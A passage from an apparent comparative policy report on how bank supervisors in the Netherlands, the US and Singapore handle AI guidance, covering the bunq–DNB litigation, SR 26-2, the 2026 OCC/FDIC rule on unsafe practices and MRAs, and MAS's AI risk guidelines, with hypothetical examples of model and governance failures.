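Challengers also need a national court that is willing to refer the question. The federation later challenged other EBA guidelines in the Conseil d'État, but this time the French judges did not refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, according to Quelhas in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*.

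### bunq against the Dutch central bank

The app-based Dutch bank bunq challenged its supervisor, the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank, DNB), over how to apply an open-ended statutory duty to a data-driven system. The Dutch anti-money-laundering act requires a bank to establish the "purpose and intended nature" of each customer relationship before it begins, but does not say how.

The bank bunq assigned new retail customers a "regular user profile" that it had built with data analysis and AI, instead of asking them what their accounts were for. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* lists some of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. The bank assumed that new customers would fit the profile and asked questions if they stopped fitting it.

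DNB investigated bunq in November 2018 and in July 2019 formally instructed it to change its practices. In DNB's view, bunq was working out the purpose of an account only after watching the transactions. The bank objected, lost, and went to the district court in Rotterdam. In February 2021 the court annulled only the part of DNB's decision about checking that bunq had carried out the instruction. Both sides appealed to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law.

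On 18 October 2022, the tribunal sided with bunq on the central point, accepting that a bank can establish the purpose of an account through a reasoned assumption (Holland FinTech, *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, 2022). The act prescribes no method, and the information only has to be good enough for the bank to assess the customer's risks. DNB had also objected that bunq updated its files on business customers without asking them anything, but the tribunal let bunq use information it already had. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that DNB could not explain why bunq had to question business customers directly, or show that bunq's statistical methods were inadequate for retail customers.

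| Disputed point | Who won? |
|---|---|
| Using a standard profile to establish the purpose of retail accounts | bunq |
| Using existing information to update the purpose of business accounts | bunq |
| Monitoring transactions against the purpose established this way | bunq |
| Investigating the source of customers' funds | DNB |
| Establishing who ultimately owns or controls a customer | DNB |
| Extra checks on politically exposed persons, such as senior officials | DNB |

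DNB won on ownership, which its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) reports but Allen & Overy's summary omits. DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025) lists only breaches of the anti-money-laundering act among the parts of the instruction that survived, so the tribunal must also have rejected the part that relied on a separate decree on prudential rules.

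The tribunal did not object to open duties themselves. In 2017 it had upheld DNB's enforcement of a duty to have an "adequate" policy for keeping the business honest. According to *Noot onder CBb 20 juli 2017* (Affourtit, 2017), the tribunal found the duty clear enough to enforce and held that firms were primarily responsible for meeting it. But firms that have to work out how to meet a duty need some freedom to choose the method. In bunq's case, DNB could not insist on its preferred method without showing why bunq's fell short.

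A supervisor enforcing an AI guideline in the Netherlands would face a similar burden. If the guideline recommended simple, explainable models and a bank used an opaque but extensively tested one, the supervisor would need evidence that the bank could not control the risk. DNB described the points it lost as insufficiently substantiated, so a supervisor with better evidence might win a similar case, for example by showing that a standard profile repeatedly missed money launderers whom a simple question would have caught.

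The ruling also did not protect bunq from later enforcement. DNB had fined the bank twice in August 2020. It reduced those fines after the tribunal's decision, and the Rotterdam court cut them further in 2023. But DNB had begun a new investigation in 2022, and it found gaps in most of the customer files it reviewed. Some files did not explain why the monitoring system had raised an alert or why bunq had closed it. The bank acknowledged that it might have accidentally missed some signs of risk.

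In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for serious deficiencies in its controls for continuously monitoring customers between January 2021 and May 2022, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). The bank had won the right to use AI for customer checks, but it still had to follow up the alerts. DNB rejected the bank's objection in its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), and bunq appealed that November.

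### Why few disputes reach a court

According to Allen & Overy, Dutch banks seldom sue their supervisor, and cases reach the appeals tribunal even less often. In its own announcement, bunq (2022) said that banks prefer to settle with DNB behind closed doors. The bank had an interest in looking brave, but Computable also reported that other banks were struggling with the same rules and that none had dared to contradict DNB.

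Confidentiality keeps many disputes from becoming public. US agencies treat examination reports, ratings and matters requiring attention as confidential supervisory information that belongs to the agency. A bank generally cannot disclose a finding without permission, and it may need permission to use one in a lawsuit. Freedom-of-information law also exempts examination reports from disclosure. One reason for this secrecy is that news of a poor rating could frighten depositors.

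A bank that is willing to sue may have nothing it can challenge. US courts generally review only final agency action, which means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. An agency can argue that a matter requiring attention fails this test because it imposes no penalty and the bank can still respond. Federal law also largely prevents courts from interfering with enforcement proceedings before the agency issues its final order. Banks can appeal important findings within the agency, but the agency is then judging its own examiners. DNB's instruction to bunq, by contrast, was a formal decision, so bunq could challenge it in court.

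Litigation is also slow, and supervision continues while a case is pending. The tribunal ruled more than three years after DNB's instruction. Before the ruling, DNB fined the bank, later found that some breaches were continuing, and gave it a last chance to correct them. Another bank may decide that it is cheaper to change its AI system than to litigate for three years.

Trade associations can sue in their own name, as the French federation did, which reduces the risk to individual banks. But an association can challenge only what it knows about, so it can contest a published AI guideline but not an examiner's confidential finding that a member cannot show compliance with it.

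## US banking: model-risk guidance and the duty to operate safely

US bank supervisors have limited their own guidance more than any court has required. For 15 years, banks treated the agencies' guidance on model risk much like a rule. In 2026 the agencies replaced it with a milder text that does not cover the newest kinds of AI. Two of them, the OCC and the FDIC, then narrowed the grounds on which their examiners can criticise a bank.

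### What SR 11-7 recommended

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the original guidance in April 2011, and bankers know it best by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It applied to quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a formula for pricing bonds or scoring credit-card applicants. Few lenders used machine learning at the time, but this definition was broad enough to cover it later.

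Under SR 11-7, a bank should keep an inventory of its models that records what each is for and who is responsible for it. The bank should also validate its models by checking whether the theory behind each one makes sense, monitoring how it performs in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the validators should find out why.

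The guidance also recommended "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, know enough to find a model's weaknesses, and have enough influence to get the model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer can't provide effective challenge, even if she is a skilled statistician, because the developer can overrule her.

The agencies wrote SR 11-7 as advice about what banks "should" do. No statute required a model inventory or a validation team, but the guidance had force because banks had a general duty to operate safely and keep adequate controls.

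### How advice became an examination standard

The guidance spread through the agencies' other documents. The OCC added a booklet on model risk to the *Comptroller's Handbook*, the manual its examiners use. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and in 2021 the agencies issued a statement on models that help banks detect money laundering, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Examiners could now routinely ask a bank for its model inventory and validation reports, and a bank that had neither would have to explain how else it controlled its models.

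The best public evidence that SR 11-7 had become binding in practice is a clarification the OCC issued to community banks in 2025. The 2011 text suggested that banks review each model at least once a year, but the OCC said its guidance did not require annual validation and should not be interpreted that way. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, as long as the frequency suited the bank's risks. The OCC probably would not have needed to say this unless some banks or examiners had been treating annual validation as compulsory.

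The correction shows that a recommendation could become stricter as it passed through handbooks, examinations and compliance departments, even at small banks with simple models. It doesn't show how often examiners based findings on SR 11-7, and outsiders can't count those findings because they are confidential.

### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the main ideas of the 2011 version but mostly describes good practice instead of recommending it. Keeping an inventory of models is "common industry practice". Validation "generally occurs" before a bank first uses a model, but a bank with an urgent need can start sooner if it pays more attention to the model's limitations. The agencies care less about where validators sit in the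 organisation than about how rigorous their review is.

Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

The agencies wrote on the first page of the guidance that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". This changed little in law, because their 2021 rules on guidance already banned such criticism, but compliance officers who have never read those rules will now see the promise in the guidance itself. A footnote adds that the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

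The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. These withdrawals could affect examinations more than the new wording, because examiners lost the detailed material that helped them turn general principles into specific questions.

### Why generative AI was left out

SR 26-2 still applies to machine-learning models that predict defaults or detect fraud, but the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Its detailed guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates card losses but not an AI agent that moves customers' money.

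The general duties still apply to the excluded systems. In the footnote that excludes them, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance "should guide" its choice of controls, the only use of the word "should" in SR 26-2. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks even if the technology changes too fast for definitive guidance.

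Banks can therefore design their own controls for AI agents, but they can't cite a federal text to show that they followed a recommended approach. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The article also cited a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, but a bank with a bad system can still face lawsuits as well as action by supervisors.

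When they issued SR 26-2, the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners could act without waiting for new rules, because they already had tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

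### The August 2026 rule on unsafe practices

Four months later, the OCC and the FDIC changed those tools with a rule that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets a new standard for matters requiring attention (MRAs). The OCC announced the rule on 27 August 2026, and it was to take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Unlike the promise in SR 26-2, the rule limits what examiners can criticise whether or not guidance is involved.

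Congress never defined an unsafe or unsound practice. Some courts relied on a description that John Horne, who chaired the agency that regulated savings institutions, gave Congress in 1966. Horne described conduct contrary to accepted standards of prudent operation whose "possible consequences" were "abnormal risk or loss or damage". In the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, the agencies kept the first half of this description and tightened the second. A practice now has to meet both parts of a test:

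1. The practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. The practice has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund.

"Likely" means more than possible. Some commenters wanted the agencies to specify a probability of at least 51%, and others wanted a time limit within which the harm had to be likely. The agencies refused both requests because they thought nobody could predict events that precisely.

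Harm to financial condition means financial losses or other negative effects on a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. These are five of the six areas in which US examiners rate a bank. The definition excludes the sixth, management, where an examiner would normally record weak oversight of an AI system. Damage to a bank's reputation does not count either, unless it affects the bank's finances.

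Whether a harm is material depends on the bank. At a large, complex or risky bank, a smaller harm can qualify, and examiners may look at a single business line. At a community bank, they will generally look at the whole institution. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC has also revised its enforcement policy so that it can act against a large bank over practices that would not prompt similar action against a small one.

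The standard for an MRA is lower. An examiner can issue one for an imprudent practice that "could reasonably be expected to" cause material financial harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, even if those conditions are not the most likely ones. An examiner can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. Anything less serious becomes a "supervisory observation", which a bank is free to ignore.

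| | Unsafe or unsound practice | MRA | Supervisory observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How probable must the harm be? | Likely, unless it has already happened | Reasonably expected in foreseeable conditions, unless it has already happened | No minimum |
| Is a violation of law enough on its own? | No, but it is a separate ground for enforcement | Yes | Not applicable |
| Must the bank correct the problem? | Yes, if the agency issues an order | Yes, according to the agencies | No |

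The agencies expect banks to correct the problem identified in a matter requiring attention (MRA), but they state that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. An agency needs a separate legal ground to issue an order.

### Best practice is no longer enough

The first part of the test affects guidelines directly. The agencies agreed with commenters that generally accepted standards do not require a bank to adopt what supervisors consider best practice, including practices that examiners notice when they compare similar banks. An examiner can therefore no longer argue that a bank is imprudent simply because better-run competitors do something it does not.

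The Treasury's AI risk framework, with its 230 control objectives, therefore has less force than it might. A missing control might help an examiner notice a problem, but the examiner would have to show that prudent banks generally accept the control as necessary and that its absence threatens the bank's finances. The public-private group that the Treasury formed also produced an AI Lexicon, which defines technical terms so that a bank's executives and its risk, compliance and IT managers "don't speak past each other", according to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*. The lexicon is also meant for bank examiners and is useful in examinations, but it doesn't set a standard of prudence.

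Commenters also asked for a list of accepted standards, particularly for novel activities. The agencies declined and left this to examiners' judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". The test is hard to apply to AI agents because banks have had little time to develop accepted standards for them. An examiner would probably have to borrow older standards. For example, banks do not let a new employee send unlimited payments without approval, so an examiner could argue that letting an AI agent do so is imprudent.

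The agencies reserved the right to find a widespread practice imprudent, so a bank can't defend an untested AI system merely by showing that its competitors haven't tested theirs.

### Two invented failures

For example, a hypothetical bank has $50 billion in assets, $5 billion in capital and $500 million in annual profits. It has used a machine-learning model to approve $10 billion of small-business loans. The model predicts that a recession would cost the bank 2% of those loans, or $200 million, but the bank trained it only on data from good years and never tested it on a recession.

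An examiner reruns the model with data from the 2008 financial crisis and estimates losses of 16%, or $1.6 billion, enough to wipe out almost a third of the bank's capital. The examiner has a strong argument that relying on an untested model for so many loans is contrary to accepted standards, and the potential harm is plainly material.

The examiner must still show that the harm is probable enough. If the economy is healthy and the loans are performing well, a serious loss may be possible but not likely, so the practice might not count as unsafe or unsound. The examiner could still issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), because a recession is reasonably foreseeable. If small businesses were already defaulting at four times the rate the model predicted, the agency would have much better evidence that material harm is likely and could seek an order to stop the lending.

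The same bank's generative AI chatbot tells customers that card payments made before midnight count as on time, but the real deadline is 5 p.m. As a result, 8,000 customers each pay a $15 late fee. These fees total $120,000, or about two hours of the bank's profits.

The bank may have been careless, but the loss is far too small to harm its financial condition, even if it refunds every fee. An examiner could not issue an MRA under the safety standard, let alone call the chatbot an unsafe practice. If the chatbot's mistakes broke no law, the examiner could only make an observation. The bank would not have to respond, and examiners could not turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank ignored it at several examinations. They could do so only if a change in the bank or its circumstances made the problem serious enough.

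The rule would also change the outcome for the bank discussed earlier, whose officers spent 11 seconds reviewing each automated loan refusal. An OCC or FDIC examiner could no longer issue an MRA for weak internal control unless the careless reviews could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm or the bank had broken a banking law. Wrongly refusing a few thousand good borrowers would cost the bank some interest, but probably not enough to be material.

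### What the agencies can still enforce

When the harm to customers is small, a violation of law is still the most direct basis for supervisors to act. The agencies count consumer-protection laws as banking laws and name the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. If the bank with the careless reviewers gave applicants the wrong reasons, an examiner could act on that even if the bank lost no money.

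The agencies intend to issue matters requiring attention (MRAs) only for "substantive" violations. These include repeated or widespread violations, violations with a more than minimal effect on customers, financial or otherwise, and misconduct by insiders. For minor violations, the agencies can tell the bank to fix the problem without issuing an MRA.

However, the OCC and the FDIC will not issue MRAs to banks with more than $10 billion in assets for violations of federal consumer financial law. Congress gave the CFPB the job of supervising those banks' compliance. If the $50 billion bank's chatbot broke one of these laws, enforcement would depend largely on whether the CFPB chose to act.

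The Interagency Guidelines on safety and soundness, which include the duty to keep appropriate internal controls, also remain in effect. Commenters asked the agencies not to base MRAs on such broad principles, and the agencies confirmed that failing to conform to the guidelines is not a violation of law for this purpose. But Congress created a separate procedure for enforcing them. An agency can require a bank that does not meet the guidelines to submit a plan for meeting them. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan or does not carry it out, the agency can issue an enforceable order.

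The August rule does not change this procedure, so an agency could still use it against a bank with poor controls over AI without showing that material financial harm is likely. The OCC and the FDIC probably would not want to, since they have just told their examiners to prioritize material financial risks.

Ratings offer another route. Examiners cannot require a bank to act on an observation, but they can use the facts behind it to support the bank's rating. A bank that ignores an observation about its AI controls may therefore receive a lower rating, which could make it harder to get an acquisition approved. This route may narrow too, because in May 2026 the council that coordinates US bank examinations proposed basing ratings more on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile.

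The new definition does not cover individual bankers. The agencies had planned to include them but realised that one employee's misconduct would rarely cause material harm to a large bank. An executive who recklessly approved a dangerous AI system could therefore face action under the older, broader standard even if the bank did not.

The rule also does not bind the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks in its system. The Federal Reserve joined in the April guidance and the promise not to criticise non-compliance with it. But its 2021 rule listed the Interagency Guidelines among the sources of law that can support a finding. The OCC and the FDIC now say that failing to conform to those guidelines is not a violation of law.

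### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, less than seven months after excluding generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate these systems. The OCC's bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes the term in its title from a 2026 executive order and uses it for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence. The definition includes ordinary fraud-detection systems, although the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems.

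It has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six headings. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes most of them in detail.

| Heading | What examiners may consider |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do, which data it can reach and when a person should review or suspend it |
| Risk | How serious a failure would be, whether the bank could reverse it and how much authority the system has |
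| Control | Human review, model risk, data, privacy, legal compliance and cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who is accountable for the system, who monitors it and what they report |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep its important services running |
| Assurance | Testing, records, outside suppliers and internal audit |

The OCC suggests judging a system by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given it, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that follows fixed rules but can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 does not cover programs based purely on fixed rules, because they do not meet the definition of a model. The newer framework therefore deals better with this kind of risk.

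The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person can approve each action before the system carries it out, or monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Monitoring works only if the person has the authority and practical ability to stop the system in time. A bank could choose between the two according to how serious, reversible and frequent the system's actions are.

The OCC says its supervisory framework for bank examiners sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and it does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept.

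A sensible compliance officer will read the framework despite its disclaimer. Morrison Foerster points out that it gives banks insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank that knows the likely questions will want to prepare answers. The disclaimer matters more when those answers are poor, because an examiner who finds that nobody monitors an AI agent must still meet the August standard before issuing an MRA. The framework will therefore probably influence what examiners ask more than what they can make banks do.

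### The states' examination playbook

State supervisors had published their own examination material two months earlier. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the states' umbrella group set out questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for classifying AI by risk. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, although most of the very largest have national charters and answer to the OCC.

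The state playbook and the OCC's framework have a similar purpose, and both sort AI systems by risk. The playbook, published in September, covers generative AI and filled a gap in federal model-risk guidance, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). The OCC's framework has since filled part of that gap for national banks.

The OCC says its framework creates no expectations for banks. But *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that state regulators are giving banks expectations for documenting how they use AI. States also supervise some nonbank financial firms, many of which federal regulators rarely examine.

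State examiners work under state law, so the August rule does not limit their findings. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. In principle, a state examiner could require such a bank to correct weak oversight of a chatbot even where an FDIC examiner could only make an observation. The practical effect will depend on each state's powers and its examiners' willingness to use them.

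State attorneys general also want Congress to take a firmer line on AI. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year.

### Is weak process an early sign of loss?

The OCC and the FDIC argue that examiners have spent too much time on policies, procedures and paperwork. They want examiners and bank managers to concentrate on risks that could cause serious losses or make a bank fail. They cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew large uninsured sums because of its financial weaknesses.

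The agencies also want to save banks money. Some banks hire consultants to help with MRAs, at rates of up to $1,200 an hour. The OCC expects fewer MRAs to save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year. The FDIC adds that criticism from examiners may discourage banks from offering useful products, though it had no data to measure the effect.

Supporters of the rule also argued from fairness, with one saying that widespread use of MRAs had moved decisions from public rule-making into private dealings with individual banks. This resembles the complaint that guidance lets agencies make rules without the proper procedure, and the agencies agreed with it.

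Critics replied that weak procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, and that by the time a serious loss is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. They also worried that banks would neglect controls to raise short-term profits, and that examiners would miss improbable but very costly disasters. The agencies answered that the critics had not demonstrated a link between weak procedures and later losses, and that such a link was inconsistent with the agencies' supervisory experience.

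The agencies' answer is not very satisfying, because it relies on experience that outsiders cannot check. The agencies hold decades of confidential findings and could compare banks' early procedural weaknesses with their later losses. If most weaknesses never led to significant losses, the case for the rule would be much stronger. Without such a comparison, neither side has shown how well procedural weaknesses predict losses.

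The critics' argument seems stronger for AI lending models than for many other controls. Loans can take years to go bad, and a flawed model may look successful in the meantime. In the invented example, an examiner could have discovered on the first day, long before small businesses started missing payments, that the bank had never tested its model on a recession. Under the new MRA standard, an examiner can act at that stage, but only after showing how the missing test could lead to material harm. Few examiners may have the time or expertise to rerun a bank's model.

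The agencies say their standard would have let examiners act early on Silicon Valley Bank, because examiners in 2022 could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable. The agencies are making that judgment with hindsight. They acknowledge that the rule could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, although they consider this unlikely.

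The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap their recent limits on bank examiners' criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The August rule leaves examiners more room to criticize banks in some areas, including cybersecurity. The agencies give the example of a bank that runs unsupported operating systems or fails to install security updates. Attackers commonly exploit such weaknesses, and an attack can shut down services and cause direct financial losses. If AI helps attackers find and exploit these flaws faster, serious harm becomes more likely, and examiners can more easily prove their case against a bank that leaves the flaws unfixed.

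## Singapore: from ethical principles to examined expectations

While two US agencies were narrowing what their examiners may criticise, Singapore's financial supervisor, MAS, was setting out in more detail what it expects of firms that use AI. MAS published a short set of ethical principles in 2018. By October 2026 it had turned them into guidelines for every financial firm in the country, with dates by which firms should meet them. MAS still cannot fine a firm for ignoring the guidelines, but it can now ask firms much more specific questions.

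### Principles, a review and a handbook

MAS issued 14 principles in 2018 under the headings of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Many concerned automated decisions about people. For example, a lender should be able to justify using a personal attribute such as age, and should give customers a way to have a decision reviewed. The principles did not make clear what records a firm should keep.

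In 2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. On 5 December it published an information paper describing the good practices it found. Banks kept central inventories of their AI and rated each use by its possible impact, complexity and how heavily the bank relied on it. MAS "encouraged" financial firms to refer to these practices, according to PwC's *FS Regulatory Updates* (2025).

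Eleven months later, MAS proposed guidelines that used the same three factors and would apply to all financial institutions. MAS would now expect insurers, fund managers and payment companies to do what some banks already did. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reported that Ho Hern Shin, an MAS deputy managing director, called the proposals "proportionate" and "risk-based".

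Industry wrote the most detailed text. MAS started Project MindForge with financial firms after generative AI advanced rapidly in late 2022. The project produced a risk framework for generative AI in November 2023, then expanded from banking into insurance and capital markets. On 20 March 2026 MAS published the project's toolkit, written by a 24-member consortium that included banks, insurers and capital-market firms. The toolkit covers traditional, generative and agentic AI.

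Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the toolkit's main handbook, which contains 17 "considerations", each with practices that a firm can adapt. Its four parts match the four areas of MAS's draft guidelines: oversight, risk-management systems, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the skills and technology a firm needs. The toolkit also includes a shorter handbook for executives. The Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on safeguards for generative AI four days later, as Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* notes.

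The consortium explained how to carry out the guidelines more than six months before MAS finalised them. This gave firms more time to prepare but made the draft harder to change, because some firms had probably begun building their systems around it. Hogan Lovells describes both documents as nonbinding but "supervisory-ready", and thinks they make MAS more likely to assess AI governance in routine inspections.

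### What industry wanted and what MAS changed

The consultation ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. The securities trade body ASIFMA (2026) strongly supported MAS's objectives but asked it to avoid blanket requirements. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters considered the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but warned that it contained detailed controls that firms "must adopt" and would probably require major compliance work.

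MAS had already built some proportionality into the draft. All four areas applied if AI was an integrated part of a firm's business, while other firms could adopt basic policies. A small fund manager whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails might need only a page of rules about confidential data and checking the results, while an insurer that uses AI to decide claims would need the full set of controls. The draft also let local branches of foreign firms rely on their group's framework if it met MAS's expectations, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*.

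The clearest change in the final guidelines is the timetable. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition period. It kept that period for oversight and risk-management systems, which firms should have in place from 7 October 2027, but doubled it for life-cycle controls and capabilities, giving firms until 7 October 2028. This second part is probably the most expensive, since it includes testing individual AI systems. The order is sensible because a firm has to know which systems it has before it can decide how thoroughly to test each one.

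MAS's final guidelines still apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and they keep the draft's four areas. MAS gave more prominence to AI from outside suppliers, which was one of several life-cycle controls in the draft and one of four key expectations in the announcement of the final guidelines.

The guidelines also cover AI agents, which the US agencies had left out of their model-risk guidance that April. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agents. Singapore banks that use agents therefore have guidance to work from, although MAS may soon add to it.

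MAS reported "strong support" among respondents for a principles-based and proportionate approach, and ASIFMA's letter is consistent with that. It is harder to agree on what is proportionate for a particular firm. Each firm must assess for itself how best to meet the expectations, and MAS's examiners can disagree with its assessment.

Firms' existing duties still apply before the later dates. If an insurer's AI wrongly rejected thousands of claims in early 2027, the insurer could not excuse its poor controls by pointing out that the guidelines gave it until October 2028.

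### What stands behind a poor assessment

MAS encourages firms to "observe the spirit" of its guidelines, according to the classification that AML-CFT reproduces. This wording helps a firm that controls its AI in an unusual but effective way. It also means a firm can follow every line of the guidelines and still disappoint an examiner who thinks its controls achieve nothing.

A firm that follows the guidelines poorly can receive a worse risk assessment from MAS, even if it has broken no law. If the firm then refuses to improve, MAS can use its binding powers, such as issuing the firm a direction or raising its capital requirement.

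The capital requirement can be expensive, as it was for DBS, Singapore's largest bank, after repeated outages of its digital services. Banks calculate how much capital they need partly from a figure for operational risk, which covers failures of systems, staff and procedures. In May 2023 MAS told DBS to multiply that figure by 1.8, up from the 1.5 it had imposed in 2022. The higher multiplier tied up about S$1.6 billion of capital in total. DBS kept this money, unlike a fine, but could no longer use it to support new loans or pay dividends. That November, MAS also barred the bank for six months from buying new businesses and making non-essential IT changes.

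The DBS case shows how far MAS's powers reach, but it is weak evidence of how MAS will enforce guidelines on AI. It involved outages that left customers unable to use their accounts, and a binding MAS notice on technology risk limits how long critical systems can be down. A bank with no outages but an incomplete list of its AI systems would almost certainly face a much milder response. No comparable AI case exists yet, since the first part of the guidelines takes effect only in October 2027.

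MAS can punish only breaches of law. Mondo Visione's *Key Enforcement Actions Taken By Monetary Authority Of Singapore In Q4 2025* (2026) reproduces MAS's statement that its options for breaches of the laws it administers include reprimands, civil penalties, orders barring individuals from the industry, and composition penalties, which a firm pays to settle an offence without prosecution. An AI agent that brought down a bank's payment system could put the bank in breach of the technology notice, and MAS would not need the AI guidelines to punish the bank. A board that never discussed AI would be much harder to punish, because MAS would have to connect the board's inattention to a legal duty.

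Individuals may face more risk than their firms. When MAS introduced earlier guidelines that covered the conduct of key staff, Baker McKenzie expected MAS to use them as a standard for assessing those people and starting disciplinary or enforcement action. The AI guidelines call for "clear accountabilities", so a firm that follows them will have recorded who is responsible for a system before anything goes wrong.

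### How an examiner could test two expectations

MAS's expectations for board oversight and the AI inventory became far more specific between 2018 and 2026. Both belong to the first phase, so examiners can ask about them from October 2027. MAS has not published a list of the evidence it will request, so the last row of the table gives only plausible examples.

| | Board oversight | AI inventory |
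|---|---|---|
| 2018 principles | The firm makes its board aware of how it uses AI | No inventory, but a suitable internal authority approves the use of AI |
| 2024 review | Banks set up forums across departments to oversee AI | Banks keep central inventories |
| 2025 draft | The board and senior managers are responsible for adequate risk frameworks | The firm keeps an accurate, up-to-date inventory and rates the risk of each use |
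| 2026 guidelines | The board and senior managers set the appetite for AI risk and assign clear accountabilities | The firm identifies, assesses and manages the risks of its AI |
| Possible evidence | Minutes, risk limits, and reports of breaches | The inventory, risk ratings, and supplier invoices to check them against |

A hypothetical Singapore insurer has 40 AI systems in its inventory. An examiner compares the inventory with the insurer's software invoices and finds six more. Five help staff take notes or draft emails, and leaving them out was careless but probably harmless. The sixth scores motor claims for fraud and automatically rejects the most suspicious ones. Last year it rejected 1,200 claims, and no employee checked any of them.

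The insurer's claims department bought the tool as an ordinary software upgrade, so nobody rated its risk. The examiner can rate it on the draft's three factors of impact, reliance and complexity. The possible impact is high because honest customers may lose their payouts, and the insurer relies on the tool completely. Even if its model is fairly simple, the tool needs much stronger controls than the five writing aids.

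The examiner then turns to the board, whose AI risk policy prohibits any system from rejecting a claim above S$5,000 without human review. Of the 1,200 rejected claims, 90 were above that limit. The minutes record a presentation on AI strategy but no report on whether the insurer was following the limit. The presentation would have helped satisfy the 2018 principle, which was about awareness. Under the 2026 guidelines, the examiner can ask who was responsible for enforcing the limit and why the board never asked about breaches.

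The two failures are connected, because the board could not enforce its limit on a system it did not know the insurer had. An examiner who asked only for the inventory and the board's policy would have thought both were in order. To find the problem, the examiner would have had to check them against the invoices and the claims.

MAS's expectations about customers did not become stricter in the same way. Under the 2018 principles, firms should explain on request what data they used to make a decision and how the data affected it. Under the 2025 draft, firms would decide how much transparency and explanation each use of AI requires, based on the risk of that use. That discretion is reasonable for a tool that sorts emails, but it leaves customers less certain about what they can ask for. It is also easier for an examiner to check that an inventory exists than to judge whether thousands of customers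 understood their explanations.

### How much room Canada and Germany leave

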